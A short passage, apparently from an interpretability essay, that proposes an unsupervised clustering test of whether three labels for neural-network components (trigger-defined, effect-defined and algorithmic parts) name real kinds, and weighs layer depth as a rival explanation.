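Neither the work on head complexity nor the work on susceptibilities compared its groups with the three labels. In a direct test, researchers would choose parts at random from every layer and measure how clear each part's triggers are, how consistently it changes the output, and whether it performs the same operation on different content. They would cluster the parts on those measurements alone, while other people labelled them without seeing the clusters.

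If the labels name real kinds, clustering the parts without labels should produce one group with clear triggers and varied effects, another with consistent effects and varied triggers, and a third that moves or combines whatever content it receives. Further groups would not matter much if they only subdivided these. The groups should also reappear in separately trained networks and under parameter decomposition, and they should predict something the researchers left out of the clustering.

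The most serious rival explanation would be that the parts group by depth. If the groups disappeared when researchers compared only parts from the same layer, the labels would be little more than names for early, middle and late layers.

Clustering the parts without labels seems more likely to produce two groups than three. Some parts are clearly better described by their triggers and others by their effects, but an algorithm usually lies in the connections between parts, so a method that examines one part at a time will miss it. To test fairly for algorithmic circuits, researchers would have to cluster whole circuits, and they would need a way to decide where each circuit ends without starting from a feature, an algorithm or a behaviour.
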